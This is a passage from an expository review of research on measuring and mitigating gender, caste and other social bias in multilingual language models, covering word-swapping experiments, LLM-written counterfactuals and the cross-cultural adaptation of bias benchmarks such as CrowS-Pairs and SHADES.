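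The results for Self-Debias contradict those from the Indian languages, where the method increased bias in mBERT and XLM-R. The two studies used different languages and different tests, and neither measured how the treated models behave in a task.

### Word lists made for one language

Some researchers build or check a word list by hand for a single language. This takes more work, but it lets them include local names and words that have no simple English equivalent.

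#### Bengali

In *Gender Bias Mitigation for Bangla Classification Tasks*, Joy, Mahy and colleagues (2024) collected 573 pairs of gendered Bangla (Bengali) words from grammar books and the internet. Because some words have more than one counterpart (the word for "brother" can correspond to "sister" or "sister-in-law"), their program generated every alternative. It also swapped names. People then corrected the names and gender words it had missed or misidentified.

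The researchers tested four existing classifiers, for sentiment, sarcasm, toxicity and hate speech. Swapping the gender words and names changed between 0.5% and 7.5% of their predictions. This test applies the same idea as Qian and colleagues' fairscore, but uses hand-checked swaps instead of a perturber.

They then used the texts whose predictions had changed as a test set and finetuned the classifiers in several ways. The table gives the number of changed predictions as a percentage of the original number.

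| Training | Sentiment | Sarcasm | Toxicity | Hate speech | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 13.8 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 46.3 | 20.4 | 76.0% |
| Original and swapped texts | 8.3 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 80.0% |
| Joint loss | 3.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 | 22.7 | 11.7 | 80.3% |

The untreated classifiers score 100 by design, because the test includes only texts on which they changed their answers. Almost any other classifier would score lower, so the fall from 100 to 20.4 with ordinary finetuning is little evidence of reduced bias. Comparing finetuning with and without the swapped texts is more useful. Adding them lowered the average score from 20.4 to 7.2 and raised accuracy.

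Most of this improvement came from hate speech. Of the 525 test texts, 243 changed category with ordinary finetuning and 36 with augmentation. For sarcasm, 5 of 45 changed with ordinary finetuning and 4 with augmentation. Augmentation also doubled the amount of training text, although it is hard to see why repeating the original texts would make a classifier treat the swapped ones more consistently.

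The joint loss is similar to counterfactual logit pairing, but it compares the vectors of the two texts instead of their predictions. If e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of the original and swapped texts, the classifier minimises

loss = task loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of e₁ and e₂)

The second term is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. Joy and colleagues prefer this method because it had the highest accuracy, but it was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than augmentation and had a higher bias score.

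The researchers also tried replacing every name and gender word with a placeholder. This reduced the bias score to zero because the original and swapped texts became identical. But accuracy on hate speech was 61.7%, compared with 79.8% for augmentation.

#### Korean and Dutch

Word swapping is easiest in languages without gender agreement, such as Korean. *User Guide for KOTE* (2022) tested it on a classifier that recognises emotions in Korean online comments, replacing words such as "female" with "male" and adding the changed comments to the training data. Bias fell, and it fell most when the added data also included a second copy of the original versions of those comments. That version's average F1 score was 0.002 higher than the untreated classifier's.

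In *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, Nastas (2025) used 619 fantasy stories told by children aged 4 to 12. A program grouped the words that referred to each character and, with a 50% chance, changed that character's gender, including the name. Nastas then continued pretraining BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on either the original or the altered stories.

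The test had 100 sentences with a missing word, such as "The [MASK] fights with the dragon", where the missing word could be "prince" or "princess". The bias score was the larger of the two words' probabilities divided by the smaller, so a score of 1 means no bias. BERTje was less biased than the untreated model in 62 sentences after training on the original stories, but in only 56 after training on the altered ones.

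Nastas reports that only the first result is statistically significant. The significance test treats the two models' counts as independent, although they always add up to 100. A sign test gives the same conclusion, with p-values of about 0.02 for 62 sentences and 0.27 for 56. In a direct comparison, the model trained on unaltered stories was less biased than the other in 55 of the 100 sentences, which could easily be chance.

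The swapping introduced errors, such as changing "de jongen" (the boy) to "de meisje" (the girl), when "meisje" requires the article "het". Nastas also suggests that some of the children's stories already contradicted stereotypes, so a swap could restore the stereotype. For example, a girl who fights a dragon in the original may become a boy in the altered version.

The two models differed a lot on individual sentences. For "The [MASK] wears a crown and rules the land", the altered stories reduced the ratio from 14.8 to 1.4, while the original stories raised it to 19.7. For a sentence about carpenters building a house, the original stories reduced the ratio from 303 to 5.9, and the altered ones reduced it to 15.9. The experiment used too few stories and test sentences to rule out a benefit from swapping, but its results agree with Görge and colleagues' English results, in which unaltered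 text often lowered bias as much as swapped text did.

#### Hindi templates

Kirtane, Manushree and Kane (2022), in *Efficient Gender Debiasing of Pre-trained Indic Language Models*, avoided agreement problems by writing sentences in which only the word for the person has to change when the gender is swapped. They put Hindi professions that have the same form for men and women into templates such as "The [PERSON] is a [PROFESSION]", then finetuned MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, on a balanced set of these sentences.

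The formula from the BEC-Pro test measured the association between professions and words for people. The best version changed only the model's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal numbers and contain less than 0.02% of its parameters.

| Words for people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | −4.17 | −1.24 |
| Masculine | −1.38 | 0.01 |
| Neutral | −2.58 | −0.79 |

Kirtane and colleagues report an average improvement of 80%, based on how much closer each of the three scores moved to zero. But a score can move towards zero without the model treating men and women more equally. The gap between masculine and feminine words fell by 55%, from 2.79 to 1.25. With natural logarithms, those gaps mean that revealing the profession originally multiplied the odds of a masculine word over a feminine one by about 16, and afterwards by about 3.5.

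The researchers used different professions for training and testing, but the same sentence templates. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning which words fit these templates. The neutral words' score moved much closer to zero too, which supports this explanation. A test with ordinary Hindi sentences would show whether the effect extends beyond the templates.

#### Maltese, Amharic and Afaan Oromo

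Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried CDA, dropout and two other methods on models for Maltese, which has grammatical gender and relatively little text for training. They created new evaluation datasets and found that methods developed for English were difficult to apply to a language with complex word forms.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias for Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Binegde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cultural bias fell by 7% to 12% in tests covering Amharic and Afaan Oromo, two official languages of Ethiopia. Native speakers checked the paper's translations of StereoSet. But the treatment combined CDA with training-data filtering and Self-Debias, so these figures don't isolate the effect of CDA.

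### Counterfactuals from a large language model

A large language model could in principle write counterfactuals in any language it knows, without a word list or grammar rules. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B do this in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili.

Their counterfactuals, unlike those in CDA for group bias, were meant to change a classifier's prediction, for example by editing a sentence about travel until the classifier labeled it as health. The results therefore show how reliably language models edit text in different languages, but not whether the edits reduce bias.

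Wang and colleagues compared editing sentences in the target language with editing them in English and translating the result. The models identified the words that mattered most for a classifier's prediction, found replacements, and put them into the sentence. The translated versions changed the prediction more often in 22 of 30 comparisons, but they also differed more from the original sentences. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, Llama's German edits on one task scored 0.87 when made directly and 0.76 when translated from English.

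Extra differences between a text and its counterfactual copy matter more when the goal is to change only the group. If the wording also differs, a model trained on the pair may learn about the wording as well as the group. Translating both texts should reduce this problem, but a translation program may still phrase two nearly identical sentences differently.

The researchers found four common types of error in the direct edits:

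- Copying: the model returned the original sentence unchanged, in 6.7% of cases on one task and 2.1% on the other.
- Negation: the model inserted a word such as "not", often without changing the correct label.
- Inconsistency: the edited text contradicted itself.
- Wrong language: the model answered in another language, often English. This happened more in Arabic and Swahili than in the European languages.

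All of these except negation could also affect a rewriter that changes gender. An unchanged copy would leave the imbalance in place, and an inconsistent edit might change a person's name but not the verbs that agree with it.

Wang and colleagues also trained mBERT on the direct edits. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The last column gives the range for counterfactuals from the three language models.

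| Test language | English training text | Text in six languages | Six languages and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.7% | 72.2% | 73.5–74.6% |
| German | 63.3% | 67.6% | 68.3–68.7% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 68.7% | 69.9–71.3% |
| Arabic | 60.1% | 63.2% | 64.8–65.1% |
| Hindi | 56.1% | 62.0% | 61.1–62.5% |
| Swahili | 48.7% | 59.0% | 55.2–57.7% |

The paper reports larger gains from multilingual than from English-only augmentation, especially for languages with less data. In Swahili, however, the whole gain came from adding ordinary text in six languages, which raised accuracy by 10 points. Adding the counterfactuals then lowered accuracy with all three language models and on both tasks. The counterfactuals helped most consistently in English and Spanish.

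Part of the problem was that many edits changed the classifier's prediction without changing the correct answer, so the new labels were wrong. Counterfactuals for group bias usually keep the original label, which avoids this error. But the Swahili results are still a warning that generated text may be least reliable in the languages that need it most. Removing unchanged copies and answers in the wrong language improved the overall results, and a program can do both before training.

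## Do the group categories and the bias tests carry over to other societies?

Some of the group categories and bias tests carry over. People in many countries share stereotypes about gender and age, but PANDA's race categories and most of the sentences in the standard bias tests come from the United States. A model can therefore score well on a translated test and still be biased against groups missing from the test. It can also score well because it processes the language poorly.

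### Categories from the US Census

Qian and colleagues took PANDA's six race and ethnicity attributes from the US Census: White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. They acknowledge that people dispute these categories even in the United States, where the Census counted people of Arab descent as white. In India, almost everyone would count as Asian, so a perturber with these attributes couldn't change the caste of a person in a text.

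Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes four broad classes that contain more than 3,000 castes and subcastes. The Indian government recognises three disadvantaged categories for affirmative action: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. They make up about two thirds of the population, and researchers call everyone else the General castes.

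Anyone building a caste perturber would have to choose between swapping individual castes and swapping the four official categories. Three thousand castes make about 4.5 million possible pairs. Using the four categories would reduce that to six, but it would ignore the ranking within each category.

Surnames are the obvious words to swap when changing a person's caste in a text. Most Indian surnames indicate caste, religion and culture, according to Vashishtha and colleagues, who used them only to select first names for their gender test and left caste to future work. But a new surname can change several things at once. Replacing Iyer, a Tamil Brahmin name, with Mukherjee, a Bengali Brahmin one, changes the region but not the caste. A useful pair would match in region and religion and differ only in caste.

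Some names don't reliably indicate a group. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, point out that "Sameer" suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. They also note that no names consistently indicate age or wealth.

### Caste bias in language models

Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 short stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers compared the castes in those stories with census figures. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes' share of the birth stories was 54 percentage points higher than their share of the population, and their share of the death stories was 57 points higher.

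The researchers also showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. This helped in some states but not others. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for another birth story overcorrected the bias, and General castes appeared less often than their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, General castes were still 43 points above their share. The significance tests for these prompts are less reliable than those for the basic prompt, because each story depended on the ones before it.

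Except in Odisha, almost all the stories with a clear religion were Hindu, although Muslims make up 14% of India's population. Seth and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates whatever majority its training text contains, so making the text more diverse may not be enough. They did not test this by training a model. If they are right, a model trained on text that matched the census could still write mostly Hindu stories, while text with equal numbers for each group would leave no majority to exaggerate.

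In the wedding stories, marriages between the broad caste groups were much more common than in real life, occurring about as often as if each partner's caste had been chosen at random. A caste perturber might have a similar problem. If it changed only one person in each text, as PANDA's does, it would turn many same-caste marriages into inter-caste ones. Many Indian families still disapprove of such marriages, so the swap would change what the story is about.

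Vedula and colleagues tested whether models hold stereotypes about caste. They adapted the question-answering test BBQ by replacing group names with hints. For example, a person who wears a janeu, a sacred thread, is probably a Brahmin. To check that people recognised the hints, they asked 110 annotators which groups the hints suggested, and kept 60 of the 140 hints. No hint about race passed this check. Only ten annotators, all in India, judged the hints about caste.

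The table shows the average bias scores of eight open models on questions that don't contain enough information to answer, where 0% is ideal.

| Dimension | Question only | With five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | 60% | 23% |
| Socioeconomic status | 43% | 4% |
| Region | 15% | 1% |
| Religion | 11% | 2% |

When the researchers replaced the hints with irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the hints seem to cause the bias. The paper describes gender as the least affected dimension. But if all six dimensions count equally, the overall average of 31% would put the gender score at about 25%, higher than the scores for region and religion.

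The average bias score was only 5% when groups were named explicitly. Replacing "Brahmin" with "Dalit" but leaving the janeu in place would miss the kind of clue that affected these models most. Caste counterfactuals would have to change customs as well as names, which a word list can't do reliably.

Other tests find caste bias too. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias and underrepresented the Valmiki and Chamar castes. The paper counts "Kshatriyas" as a biased answer to a test sentence about which group formed India's nobility "by virtue of their physical power". But Kshatriyas are traditionally the class of rulers and warriors, so the answer could just reflect history.

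*IndiCASA* (2025) reports caste bias scores from 17.1 for Gemma-3 1B to 32.5 for Phi-3.5, where higher means more biased. It also reports that Gemma models often refused to respond to prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A refusal avoids an offensive answer, but it doesn't show that the model would treat applicants of different castes or religions equally.

### Languages without "he" and "she"

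Gender categories carry over more easily than gendered words. As Zhou and Lu point out, Thai "khao" and Indonesian "dia" can both mean "he" or "she". An Indonesian translation of the earlier 100 sentences about engineers, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she", would have "dia" in all 100, so swapping pronouns would change nothing.

The sentences could still connect engineers with men through names and nouns. Some Indonesian family words, such as "ibu" (mother) and "bapak" (father), indicate gender, while others, such as "kakak" (older sibling), don't. People also use "ibu" and "bapak" as forms of address. A swap list would have to include the gendered words, along with local names.

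The models in Zhou and Lu's experiments did react to gender in these languages. The table shows their normalised bias score, which does not indicate which group the model favours.

| Model | English | Russian | Indonesian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 41.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 19.0 | 40.9 | 14.9 | 33.3 |

Zhou and Lu suggest that Russian grammar strengthens gender bias because past-tense verbs change with the gender of the subject. Gemma 3's results fit this explanation, but XLM-R had its lowest bias score in Russian and its highest in Thai. Grammar affects which words a program can swap, but these results don't show that grammar determines how biased a model is.

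### When the masculine means everyone

In French, "les ingénieurs" can mean male engineers or all engineers, while "les ingénieures" means only women. German has the same ambiguity.

Suppose a French text mentions "les ingénieurs" 90 times and "les ingénieures" 10 times, and 60 of the masculine mentions are about engineers in general. Men then account for 30 of the 40 mentions that specify a gender, or 75%, although 90% of all the mentions are masculine. A model that gives the masculine form a probability of 90% has learned French usage correctly. It may also associate engineers with men, but we can't tell how strongly from that probability alone.

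Comparing occupations can help distinguish grammatical convention from stereotype. If a model favors the masculine equally for engineers and nurses, convention could explain it. A much stronger preference for engineers makes a stereotype more likely, although writers may also use the general masculine more often for some jobs than others. Zmigrod and colleagues' Spanish test has the same uncertainty, because "el ingeniero bueno" could describe good engineers in general. The change in the test scores after treatment is easier to interpret than the original gap.

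The convention also makes automatic swapping risky. Changing "les ingénieurs" to "les ingénieures" in a sentence about a professional exam would turn a rule for all engineers into a rule for women. A program would first have to work out whether the sentence refers to particular men.

Translation can add a gender that the original didn't have. In *CrowS-Pairs*, a sentence about a slim lifeguard tests for bias about physical appearance. The French version uses the masculine "maître-nageur", so a reader may take the lifeguard to be a man.

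### Adapting CrowS-Pairs

That translation comes from *French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022). One native French speaker translated each of the 1,508 American pairs, and another checked the result. The team kept 1,467 pairs and dropped 41, including one about a man called DeShawn who sees members of the Ku Klux Klan.

Many of the other pairs needed changes as well as translation. The researchers replaced names in 361 pairs and changed other cultural references. For example, Mexicans who love to cook tacos became Moroccans who love to make couscous. The researchers also corrected some of the original dataset's faults.

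French grammar made it harder to change only the group named in a sentence. The obvious translation of "Women talk a lot" is "Les femmes sont bavardes", but with men the adjective becomes "bavards". The translators chose "parlent à tort et à travers" (talk without thinking) because the phrase stays the same for women and men.

Névéol and colleagues asked volunteers to contribute French stereotypes. They received 229 statements from 26 people and kept 210. Some are about regional accents, for example the claim that people from Lorraine sound ridiculous. They recruited mainly through the French research community, so the set may miss stereotypes more familiar outside it.

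The table compares CrowS-Pairs scores on the translated and French-written pairs. The first three models are French, and the ideal is 50.

| Model | Translated pairs | Pairs written in French |
|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT | 59.9 | 56.1 |
| FlauBERT | 54.4 | 47.2 |
| FrALBERT | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| mBERT | 50.2 | 57.1 |

mBERT would seem almost perfectly balanced if it were tested only on the translated pairs. But the pairs originally written in French didn't consistently reveal more bias, since all three French models scored lower on them. With 210 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. The two sets also cover different stereotypes. Gender and nationality account for almost 60% of the French-written pairs, compared with about a third of the whole dataset.

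Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024), in *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary*, extended the dataset to Arabic, Catalan, German, Italian, Maltese, Argentine Spanish and simplified Chinese, adding 11,139 pairs. They also revised the English and French versions. In English, they found 275 pairs that differed in more than one word and could correct all but three. In French, they found 252 such pairs and could not correct 81 of them, 75 because of grammar.

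When the test was adapted for other societies, the sentence about Mexicans and tacos became one about Turks and döner in German and one about Japanese people and sushi in Chinese, while the Italian version kept the Mexicans and tacos. Each version may suit its own society, but the versions no longer all measure prejudice against the same group. A model that scores 55 in German and 60 in Chinese is therefore not necessarily more biased in Chinese.

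A literal translation of an English bias test would keep the same groups, but some of the stereotypes would mean little to local people. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers who rely on automatic translations of English tests may underestimate biases specific to a culture.

### Stereotypes from around the world

Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) built *SHADES* from 304 stereotypes from 37 regions instead of starting with an American list. Native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew, translated one another's contributions, and marked where people would recognise each stereotype. Researchers can therefore test a model in Hindi on stereotypes that people in India recognise, and separately on ones that are common only elsewhere.

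Stereotypes about gender were by far the most widely shared, which suggests that tests for gender bias carry over to other societies better than other bias tests do. Local people wrote the SHADES dataset, but it still has gaps. Its main categories include nationality and ethnicity but not caste or religion, and it does not yet cover sub-Saharan Africa.

For models that predict text, Mitchell and colleagues compare each stereotype with a sentence about a different group. If B is the beginning that the two sentences share, S is the rest of the stereotype and C is the rest of the other sentence, then

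bias score = log P(S | B) ÷ number of tokens in S − log P(C | B) ÷ number of tokens in C

Dividing each ending's log probability by its number of tokens keeps a longer ending from seeming less likely just because it is longer. For example, if S has two tokens and a log probability of −6, and C has three tokens and a log probability of −12, the score is −3 − (−4) = 1. A positive score means that the model gives the stereotype a higher log probability per token. In tests of Qwen2 and Llama 3 in English and Chinese, both model families had positive scores for some gender stereotypes in both languages. The highest average score, 0.43, came from the largest Qwen2 model for Chinese stereotypes about women and girls.

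The researchers also asked five chat models whether they agreed with each stereotype, and separately whether they disagreed. Bloomz often seemed to answer "no" to both questions, so its answers may reflect a general tendency to answer "no" more than agreement or disagreement with the stereotype. In Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, the models consistently failed to give meaningful answers. These were fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

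Tests in which models write freely may catch stereotypes that nobody thought to list. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, had models write stories for its StereoTales dataset. It found that harmful associations changed with the language of the prompt and focused on groups that matter locally. If that finding holds, reducing a model's stereotypes in English may leave others that appear only in another language.

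### Low scores from poor language skills

Zhou and Lu found that Qwen 2.5 had an average bias score of 26.4 in Chinese but 13.0 in Thai. They attribute the lower Thai score to the model's poor understanding of the language. If a model can't connect the word for "woman" with the rest of a sentence, replacing it with the one for "man" will hardly change the sentence's probability.

The score alone can't confirm this explanation. Qwen scored even lower, at 11.4, in English, which it handles well. Weak language skills don't always lower the score either. XLM-R and mBERT had their highest averages in Thai, at 63.4 and 90.7, although Thai makes up only about 0.4% of the web pages in Common Crawl. This measure counts any change in probability, including erratic changes unrelated to stereotypes.

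Other bias tests have similar problems, but an extra check can often reveal them:

| Test | How a model with poor language skills could get a good score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Choosing at random gives about 50. | Does the model prefer sensible sentences to meaningless ones? |
| Normalised bias score | Ignoring the group word gives a score near 0. | The same |
| BBQ | Guessing gives a bias score near 0. | How often is the model right when the text contains the answer? |
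| Fairscore | Giving every text the same label gives 0. | How accurate is the model on the task? |

Fort and colleagues' Maltese results show why this matters for languages with little text. A model trained specifically on Maltese scored 55.4, while the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R scored 52.5 and 48.1. These two may be less biased, or they may process Maltese too poorly to detect the stereotypes. Fort and colleagues report only the bias scores, which are consistent with either explanation.

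### How to test whether debiasing transfers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether finetuning on PANDA reduces a chat model's bias in Hindi. A convincing experiment would need the following:

1. Three versions of the model: one untreated, one finetuned on PANDA's original sentences and one finetuned on the rewrites.
2. Two sets of test sentences, with separate scores: carefully adapted translations, and stereotypes that people in India wrote. The second set should cover caste and religion, with contributions from people in the groups concerned.
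3. Hindi speakers to check that each pair is grammatical, and that its names and other cues suggest the intended group.
4. Enough sentences to detect a realistic change. A CrowS-Pairs score based on 1,500 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 points for 210 pairs.
5. A task in Hindi, such as question answering, where the correct answer shouldn't depend on the group.
6. Tests of the model's Hindi before and after finetuning.

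*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* offers an example to follow for the last step. The researchers measured whether the text was in the right language, how fluent it was, and how many new words it used instead of repeating the prompt. They also tested the models with exam questions. They calculated fluency only for text in the right language, so a model that usually switched to English could still get a good fluency score. Researchers therefore have to report how often the text is in the right language along with its fluency.

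If the model trained on the rewrites does better on the bias tests than the one trained on the originals, and its Hindi is no worse, the changed group words have probably reduced its bias in Hindi. If it improves only on the translated sentences, the benefit may be limited to stereotypes that India shares with the United States. PANDA contains no caste swaps, so less caste bias would be especially strong evidence that the model had learned to rely less on group membership in general.
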